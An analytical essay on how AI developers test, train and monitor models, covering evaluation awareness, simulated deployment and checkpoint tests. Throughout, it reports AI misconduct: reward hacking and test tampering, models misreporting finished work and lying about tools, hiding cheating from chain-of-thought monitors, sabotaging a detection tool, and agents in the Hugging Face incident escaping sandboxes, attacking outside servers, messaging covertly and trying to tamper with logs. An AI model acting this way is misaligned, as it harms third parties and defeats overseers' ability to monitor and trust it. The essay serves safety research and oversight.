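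Even these bounds are optimistic. A hundred slightly reworded versions of one scenario are not a hundred independent trials, because the model is likely to pass or fail them together. The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. For example, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents. The automated search had missed a further set of transcripts, which contained a fourth.

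Testers can find rare failures faster by concentrating on situations where those failures are more likely, so constructed scenarios remain necessary. However, the resulting failure rate does not apply to ordinary use unless the testers also know how often such situations come up.

### When the model recognises the test

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently than it would in real use, a clean result describes only its behaviour in tests.

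*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, measured this in GPT-5.2. The researchers showed complete transcripts of the model's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had monitors search the model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people are overseeing it. In the table, "simulated use" means replayed conversations from real users, and "scheming" means covertly working against what developers or users want.

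| Source of the transcripts | Separate copy called it a test | Model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Model reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The unweighted average for the first measure across the six groups of traditional tests is 99.72%. The range is more informative, because the average gives a group of 360 questions the same weight as a group of about 10,000 scenarios, but both show that GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every traditional test.

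Williams and colleagues found that the separate copy spotted tests largely from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". A model that can spot a test afterwards, when asked, may not notice it during the work or act on it. The two measures based on the model's own reasoning better indicate whether it does, and they too were far higher in alignment tests than in real use.

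If a model has one failure rate when it believes it is in a test and another when it does not, traditional tests measure almost only the first, and the 3/n bound does not apply to the second. If the model takes 5% of real uses for tests, its behaviour in the other 95% depends on the second rate, which 10,000 trials without a failure would not limit. This is a worst case, since most models probably behave fairly similarly in both settings. But that judgement rests on other evidence, and more trials of the same kind would not strengthen it.

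In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions. Such actions became much rarer in the tests, but the models also reasoned more often that they were being tested, so it was hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside a test. The scheming tests in the table come from this study. GPT-5.2, a later model, mentioned being in an alignment test in more than a quarter of them.

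Recent evidence suggests that models don't always behave better when they think someone is watching. OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It thinks this is partly because of what a model believes the test is for. For example, a model that thinks it is in a hacking contest might treat a warning as part of the puzzle. Anthropic researcher Oscar O'Rahilly similarly reports in the Russian-language article *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) that Claude may keep to its limits better when it believes a situation is real.

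Tests can therefore also make a model look worse than it is, not just better. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that ignores rules in tests may do real harm if it mistakes a live system for a test.

A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has done so. To look for this, Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which try to link patterns of activity inside a model to concepts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company applied them to Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator using these tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

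This catches awareness that a search of the chain of thought would miss, but it depends on the tools and the judge interpreting the activity correctly. It also leaves out the most useful fact, which is whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this. The criticism seems right to me for release decisions, because 43% could be harmless if the model would have made equally good choices without the awareness.

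In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to notice tests but asks it to behave as if the consequences may be real, so it is worth measuring directly whether Claude behaves this way.

Developers are also trying to make tests harder to recognise. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an extension of Petri that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this version than in the original. Anthropic has begun to build scenarios from real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The gains may not last, because a setting that one model accepts as real may look artificial to the next. Safety precautions can also make tests less realistic. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests with internet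 access to protect outsiders, although many agents have that access in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation tests a new model on real conversations before release. Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an older model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next response. An automated audit searched these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and GPT-5 graders counted instances of 20 known kinds, from sexual content to lying about tool use. After release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new model, so OpenAI could compare its forecasts with the model's actual behaviour.

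The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but its forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

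OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered. According to the paper, the team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, but not all of them were made before release. After seeing the outcomes, the team also corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made its method look worse.

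The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
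| Claiming to have finished work when it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on lying about tools, in the first row, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. It predicted that the rate of false facts would fall by about half, but the rate rose instead, to about 2.5 times the forecast. The largest miss was calculator hacking, which means using the browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a web search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the behaviour became about three times as common, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues blame differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. They say they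 have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause, but acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current system.

OpenAI compared the method with its existing "Challenging Prompts" test, which uses real prompts that had previously led to misbehaviour. Among cases where the true rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as the simulation, and OpenAI found no support for its main hypothesis that simulation would beat this assumption. However, the simulation was more accurate than the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot. Forecasts matter most in those categories, but nobody knows for certain before release which ones they will be.

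The audit of new behaviour was more encouraging. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release if OpenAI had been running the audit then. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, so it is weak evidence that the audit would catch subtler ones.

Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' replies, and gave it a copy of the original code, records of past replies and read-only access to some services. It tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its staff had used a coding agent. A GPT-5.4 judge, shown one real and one simulated continuation, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time,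 close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra material, the figure was 11.6%. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

Outside auditors can also use the method, but less accurately than the company they are checking. The average error was 2.44-fold with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent data. Estimates based on WildChat identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance.

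Replay removes most of the clues that a model could use to recognise a test, but it can still miss rare behaviour. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding an unfamiliar behaviour takes more than one example, so the audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out new types of behaviour only at rates above roughly 1 in 35,000, and only on the assumption that it would catch any type that appeared ten times. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that the previous model lacked. Because the graders read the chain of thought to detect deception, a model that learned to hide its intentions there could pass.

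### Using the results in a release decision

A bad result is the easiest to act on. If a model repeatedly exceeds its permissions in a realistic test, the developer has a good reason to retrain it, restrict it or hold it back, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The developer should still check whether the model treated the situation as a game, but can do so while the model stays unreleased.

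Comparisons between models are also reasonably useful. OpenAI found that models that scored better on its test of whether models obey warnings tended to do better in real use, even though the rates in the test and in real use differed. A new model that does clearly worse than its predecessor is therefore worth investigating. For common misbehaviour in chat, replayed conversations can also show roughly how often it occurs, which helps a company decide which problems to fix first.

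None of these tests can show that a model will never do something catastrophic. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. This is a particular problem for agents that work for days with new tools, because there may be no earlier use to replay in tests.

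Anthropic treats its alignment tests as one part of a larger argument. Its August risk report concludes that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned across all its behaviour without the company knowing. The report gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. It says each ground alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". It then argues separately that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if its conclusion were wrong.

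These arguments could fail for some of the same reasons, so together they make a weaker case than independent arguments of the same strength would. Experience with earlier models comes partly from tests that those models may have recognised. The safeguards are not fully separate either. Business Standard reports that Anthropic accepts its models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, which would weaken confidence that the models can't exploit gaps in it.

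## Shaping and checking behaviour during training

Training tasks may reward a bad behaviour for weeks before a pre-release test reveals it. Developers try to prevent this by checking the tasks before a model trains on them. They also test the model during training, when they can still go back to an earlier version.

### How a scoring rule teaches cheating

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt at a task. The grader may be a short program or another model, and it can only check for signs that the model has done the work. For example, it might run ten tests on a program the model was supposed to repair, and award a point if they all pass. The model can earn that point by repairing the program, but also by rewriting the tests, or by making the program report success and quit before the tests run. Researchers call these shortcuts reward hacking. Training strengthens whatever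 behaviour earned the point, including these shortcuts.

A model may take a shortcut very rarely at first. But shortcuts usually work, while honest work on a hard task often fails, so training gradually makes the model take them more often. Impossible tasks are worse, because only attempts that cheat can score. In its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic says that hackable and impossible environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

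Habits learned in one environment can also appear in others. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Neither habit is dangerous in itself, but in both cases the model wrote to suit its grader rather than its user.

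### From cheating to sabotage

Anthropic had already found that cheating could lead to much worse behaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about several ways to cheat, through specially written documents or through its instructions. They then trained it with RL on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs that they knew to be hackable. The extra information ensured that the model would find the shortcuts, but the researchers did not train it to deceive people or sabotage anything.

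The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on the researchers' tests for other kinds of misalignment. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its responses, for example by planning a friendly answer to hide a hostile aim. When they had it work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

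Standard safety training on chat-style conversations only partly fixed the model's misbehaviour. It then behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the problem was gone.

Three remedies worked: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. With the third, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75–90%. This is probably because the text used in pretraining links cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, so a model that learns to break the rules also learns to misbehave in other ways. When the instructions permit cheating, the model breaks no rule by doing it. Inoculation prompting doesn't stop the cheating, so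 it is most useful for limiting the misalignment caused by cheating that reviewers miss.

The researchers made cheating easy to discover and chose vulnerable environments, so the study shows that this kind of spread can happen, but not how often in ordinary training runs.

Anthropic's August post describes a follow-up with a larger set of flaws. The company trained an Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments that models had hacked during training runs or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulated scenarios, some of them based on the summer's security incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and it would give advice on building bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader.

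Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several public Claude models. None misbehaved as much. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that training on the flawed environments caused the change. But all 80 environments had known flaws, while a production run mixes flawed and sound environments. Another model also simulated the results of every action.

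Anthropic also says that its work on environments this spring is a major reason its production models are unlikely to behave this way. That may be true, but the experiment can't establish it. A direct test would be to train one model on the environments as they were before the spring and another on the repaired set. Anthropic accepts that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

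### Reviewing the environments

The most direct way to prevent all this is to find flawed environments before a model trains on them. Reviewers check whether an honest attempt can succeed, whether a dishonest one can, and whether the tools and permissions work as intended. Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to reward hacking, and has been building tools to catch bad behaviour in RL since that model. These tools grew from a few classifiers (programs that sort activity into categories) into an automated review of every environment before and during a run.

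By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them with this system, and a person had to decide what to do about each one that the system flagged. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It wrote a specification that every environment and reward had to meet, rebuilt its review process, and asked the environments' owners to test and fix them. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run.

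During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The figure includes tasks that were only broken or misconfigured, as well as tasks that rewarded cheating. It is still high for a company that had been screening environments for over a year, and it suggests that a lab without a similar review would find at least as many if it checked.

The freeze came months before Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company suspects that flaws it had failed to remove contributed to those incidents. It also found that its own reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left bad environments in training longer than necessary. This mistake is easy to make when warnings arrive faster than people can investigate them, and Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

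After the incidents, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect models that probe or try to escape their environment. By the end of August, most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review and others needed an improved classifier.

In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without going out of bounds. It also said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. One probable reason is that a stronger model can find flaws that the reviewers, and the weaker models helping them, missed.

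### Scoring rules and penalties

Some flaws are easy to repair once found. A developer can put the tests where the model can't edit them, remove an impossible task, or add a second grader that checks how the model got its answer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes broader changes for RL on the company's most capable models. OpenAI is improving its reward models, which are trained to score other models' work, so that they detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across many tasks. It also trains models to be more honest about what they have done and what they can't do.

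Graders can also penalise cheating when they catch it. Suppose that an honest attempt succeeds with probability q and earns 1 point, and a cheat always earns 1 point unless the grader catches it. The grader catches a fraction d of cheats and gives each of those a score of −c. The average score for cheating is then 1 − d(1 + c). Cheating scores worse than honest work only if

d > (1 − q)/(1 + c)

The table gives the share of cheats that a grader would have to catch under this simple model.

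| Chance that honest work succeeds | If a caught cheat scores 0 | If a caught cheat scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | More than 70% | More than 35% |
| 5% | More than 95% | More than 47.5% |
| 0% | Cheating never scores worse | More than 50% |

Withholding the point therefore only weakly deters cheating on hard tasks, and doesn't deter it at all on impossible ones. A penalty works much better, but a large one can cause problems if the grader sometimes mistakes honest work for cheating.

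The bigger problem is that a grader catches some kinds of cheating more often than others. If it catches 90% of crude cheats and 5% of subtle ones, the penalty removes the crude ones while the subtle ones still earn reward. The detection rate then appears to improve as the cheating gets harder to see. Anthropic says it modified its new training classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Developers can also keep some detectors out of the scoring, so that staff can see what the model is doing without training it to hide it.

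### Why graders should not read the chain of thought

Models often write down a plan to cheat before they carry it out, so the chain of thought is one of the best places to detect reward hacking. Developers may be tempted to have the grader read it and penalise any plans to misbehave.

In an experiment published in March 2025 as *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to monitor its work. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. After a little of this training, the model cheated less and did more of the real work. With more training, it still cheated at a significant rate but stopped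 revealing its intention in the chain of thought, so the monitor could no longer detect the cheating.

For this reason, both OpenAI and Anthropic now try to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought. A monitor can still read it, as long as the monitor's findings don't affect the model's score. The separation is imperfect, because staff who discard every version of a model whose reasoning looks bad are also selecting for reasoning that looks good. But a few decisions by people put far less pressure on the model than millions of automatic adjustments.

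The rule has proved hard to follow. Anthropic found that several software misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the chain of thought by accident, and it added technical protections during the April freeze. OpenAI made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some graders had access to the chain of thought during RL for several recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and the review mostly agreed with its analysis. The review drew on discussions with OpenAI staff, but it is still a useful outside check.

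These accidents matter because damage to the chain of thought is difficult to notice. A model that has learned to leave misbehaviour out of its reasoning can write much the same reasoning as a model that is behaving well. OpenAI now measures monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Measuring it during training could reveal a decline while an undamaged checkpoint still exists. The tests have to include cases where the developer already knows that the model is misbehaving, because otherwise a low number of warnings could mean either that the model is behaving well or that it is concealing its misbehaviour.

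### Tests at checkpoints

Even a careful review of environments will miss some flaws, so developers also test the model itself as it trains. The first frontier safety frameworks scheduled tests for dangerous capabilities by "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for a test after every fourfold increase and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in draft that December, called for one after every doubling and after any major breakthrough in methods.

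If compute grows by a factor G and the developer tests each time it grows by a factor k, the number of tests is

log G / log k

Over a sixteenfold increase in compute, OpenAI's schedule of testing at every doubling gives four tests, at 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the starting amount. Anthropic's schedule of testing at every quadrupling gives two, at 4 and 16 times. In a single run, half of all the compute is used between the last two tests under OpenAI's schedule, and three quarters under Anthropic's. A dangerous ability that emerged over a threefold increase could therefore develop fully between two of Anthropic's tests, while OpenAI's schedule would have included at least one test during that growth. More frequent tests take more staff time and delay the run more often, and they help only if they are good enough to detect the change.

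When most progress came from larger pretraining runs, compute was a reasonable guide to when to test a model. It works much less well for RL, where a fairly small amount of additional training can change a model's behaviour. If RL adds 20% to the compute spent on pretraining, a rule that requires testing each time compute doubles would not require any tests during RL, even though that is when the model learns to act and may learn to cheat.

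Policies have since moved away from a single interval. Anthropic's second version, from October 2024, kept the fourfold increase as one trigger for a full assessment but replaced the three-month limit with six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. The version in force since February 2026 centres on published Risk Reports. OpenAI's 2025 framework ties testing to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, including powerful agents that only its own staff use. METR finds that AI companies' policies typically call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment.

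This flexibility lets a company test when something important has changed, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a test is overdue. Anyone who knew how much compute a company had used could check whether it had tested at "every doubling", but only the company can judge whether a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

The best time to test behaviour is often before the large run starts. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it trained smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. A small run can expose a bad scoring rule using less compute, though a larger model may find a shortcut that the smaller one missed.

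### Continuing, repairing or rolling back

When a checkpoint shows a bad habit, the developer can fix the training environment and continue, train against the habit, or return to a checkpoint from before the habit formed. Continuing is fastest, but the model has already learned the habit and may repeat it elsewhere. Training against the habit may teach the model to hide it. Returning to an earlier checkpoint avoids both problems if the developer can work out when the habit began and has removed its cause.

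When Mythos Preview started writing to an imaginary reviewer, Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments responsible, and resumed from a checkpoint from before the model learned the behaviour. The loss was modest, but it would have been much larger if nobody had noticed for a month. This is a good argument for frequent checks, even when each one finds little.

OpenAI went back further with GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to act without permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger TheZvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to start new RL runs from the same base model. That would keep the expensive pretraining and replace the RL stage, the more likely source of the problem.

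A rollback is less effective if the discarded model has already influenced others. Labs use models to write training data and to grade other models' work, so a behaviour can persist in other models after the lab discards the checkpoint where it first appeared. OpenAI published guidelines for RL training on 28 September 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI asks developers in these guidelines to be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, so that they can remove its effects if necessary.

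### OpenAI's guidelines for RL training

The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* bring most of these practices together. OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, and hopes this will eventually become a full safety case. The guidelines cover only RL, not internal or public deployment. According to 卜's Chinese-language summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them.

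The alignment part of TheZvi's outline starts with the training data. AI agents and people review the datasets, and the agents also repair faulty environments. Developers adjust graders to penalise exploits, and do not show the graders the chain of thought. The outline also lists analysis of earlier runs, worst-case stress tests, and "backtesting", which usually means checking whether a test would have caught known failures.

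To test containment, the guidelines recommend using checkpoints from the current run to attack the sandbox, after a safety analysis. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also wants developers to attack every service the model could access during training, such as a stored copy of web pages, and to keep records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter. Live monitors and automatic pauses provide further protection.

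After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to look for the cause. They might repeat part of the training without an environment they suspect, or rerun the model many times from the same point while changing one detail. OpenAI wants developers to publish the findings.

The most unusual proposal is that developers should track evaluation awareness, meaning how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds above which work can't proceed. Developers would then have to improve the tests or the model before relying on results that awareness may have distorted.

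The effect of a threshold on test awareness depends on how the developer measures awareness. In OpenAI's study, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 identified nearly every traditional test, so a threshold based on that method would have blocked almost any run. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought is more lenient but easier to defeat. In its research on metagaming, OpenAI warns that a model may stop writing its reasoning about oversight in a readable form as training continues.

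Later research at OpenAI suggests that whether a model knows it is being tested may, on its own, be the wrong thing to measure. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it if the purpose was wrong.

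A threshold on test awareness could therefore stop a run in which the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. It could also allow a run in which the model rarely mentions tests but badly misunderstands their purpose. A better threshold would limit the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, which OpenAI has begun to track. But a model in training is not yet in real use, so developers would have to estimate the gap from earlier models or simulations. Awareness is easier to measure, and it is still a reasonable warning sign that the tests need work.

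TheZvi thinks that fully adopting the guidelines would put the industry far ahead of where it is now, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also count it as an incident whenever a model tries or intends to do something seriously wrong, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. This would be especially useful during training, because a blocked attempt reveals a dangerous habit while developers can still return to a version of the model without it.

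## Monitoring training runs and stopping them

Developers need to watch training runs and tests in progress so that they can learn from blocked attempts and, when an attempt succeeds, stop the model before it does more damage. OpenAI failed at this twice in 2026. In July, its models had unauthorised internet access for eleven days before an alert led anyone to stop them. In September, an alert came within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

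### From a flag to a stop

OpenAI described its current monitoring system in October 2026. Small programs first screen a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. They use little compute, and they produce some false alarms because OpenAI would rather check too much than miss something. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a reviewer model then reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer also finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened from a fuller record. For sensitive work, the system also compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI (in Spanish).

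A simple calculation shows why one layer of review isn't enough. Suppose one in a million stretches of activity is dangerous, and a reviewer catches 99% of dangerous stretches but also flags 1% of harmless ones. For every real alarm, staff would get about 10,000 false ones, and they would soon stop reading the alarms. Now suppose three such reviewers work in sequence, each checking only what the previous one flagged. They would produce about one false alarm for each real one and still catch 97% of the dangerous stretches.

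These error rates are invented, and the result holds only if the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If all three rely on the same evidence, such as the agent's written reasoning, an agent that misleads one may well mislead them all.

After the alert, people have to decide what to do. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, the most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff at any hour, and the staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default, because an unnecessary pause usually does far less harm than a break-in. The last step, carrying out the decision, turned out to be harder than it sounds.

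OpenAI also tracks how often its monitors flag a model during reinforcement learning, and considers the trend when deciding whether to continue or change the training. A gradual rise can be a warning even if no single event needs an urgent response.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. As usual in a capability test, the company had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. Most of the trouble came from IM1, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

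Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them (22%). The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

On 8 July, agents got onto the internet and started looking for answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might host. On 10 July, one found working Hugging Face login credentials that were already public. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of those systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

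Much of this didn't even help the agents cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the answers they needed. But some had read the public version of the test's code and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found each answer. Many agents therefore kept attacking another company, although OpenAI's own version of the test had no such check.

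Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems. Agents gained administrator access to a whole cluster there the same day. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same incident.

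Even then, stopping everything took several days. To stop a model reliably, a company has to know everywhere the model is running. OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving IM1 and its close relatives. On 29 July, they found another copy from the same family still in light use.

### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

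Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs before the alert on 19 July and failed to act on others.

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board or its significance |
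| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had failed under the agents' activity, and staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control | Staff took it offline, repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff investigated and stopped the tests |

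On 27 June, the tool raised an alarm and staff correctly traced it to the test and the message board, but they let the run continue. On 5 July, staff seem to have treated the problem mainly as a security fault. They fixed the weakness they had found but didn't stop the models that were looking for such weaknesses, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests restarting.

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day says they "should have". The blog post describes OpenAI's responsibility more accurately, because somebody had gained administrator-level control of an internal service and the company resumed the tests two days later.

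OpenAI also had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It had concentrated them on internal use and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. A monitor that only watches would not have lowered the test scores, as refusals and filters would have.

These agents would have been fairly easy to catch. One wrote in its reasoning that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". Others refused to take part and said why. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind IM1 and found that out-of-bounds probing and serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased as training went on. If staff had followed those trends at the time, they would have had reason to worry about IM1 before testing it.

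OpenAI brought in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, who worked at its offices for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title, says that agents found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs.

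Tampering with logs is particularly worrying for oversight because investigators depend on those records. OpenAI says the attempts it observed were aimed almost entirely at the automated graders, and that none changed the logs its graders and monitors use. The outside team reported that OpenAI had not redacted anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

But they examined only the agents' behaviour, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes every row in the table above. The investigators could independently examine what the agents did that week, but the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why its staff didn't stop the agents sooner.

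### Test incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety tests also harmed outsiders. According to Hindustan Times (2026), the company reported in its filing for a stock market listing that four of its models accessed real computer systems during safety evaluations, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An outside testing partner had left internet access on, despite instructions to keep it off.

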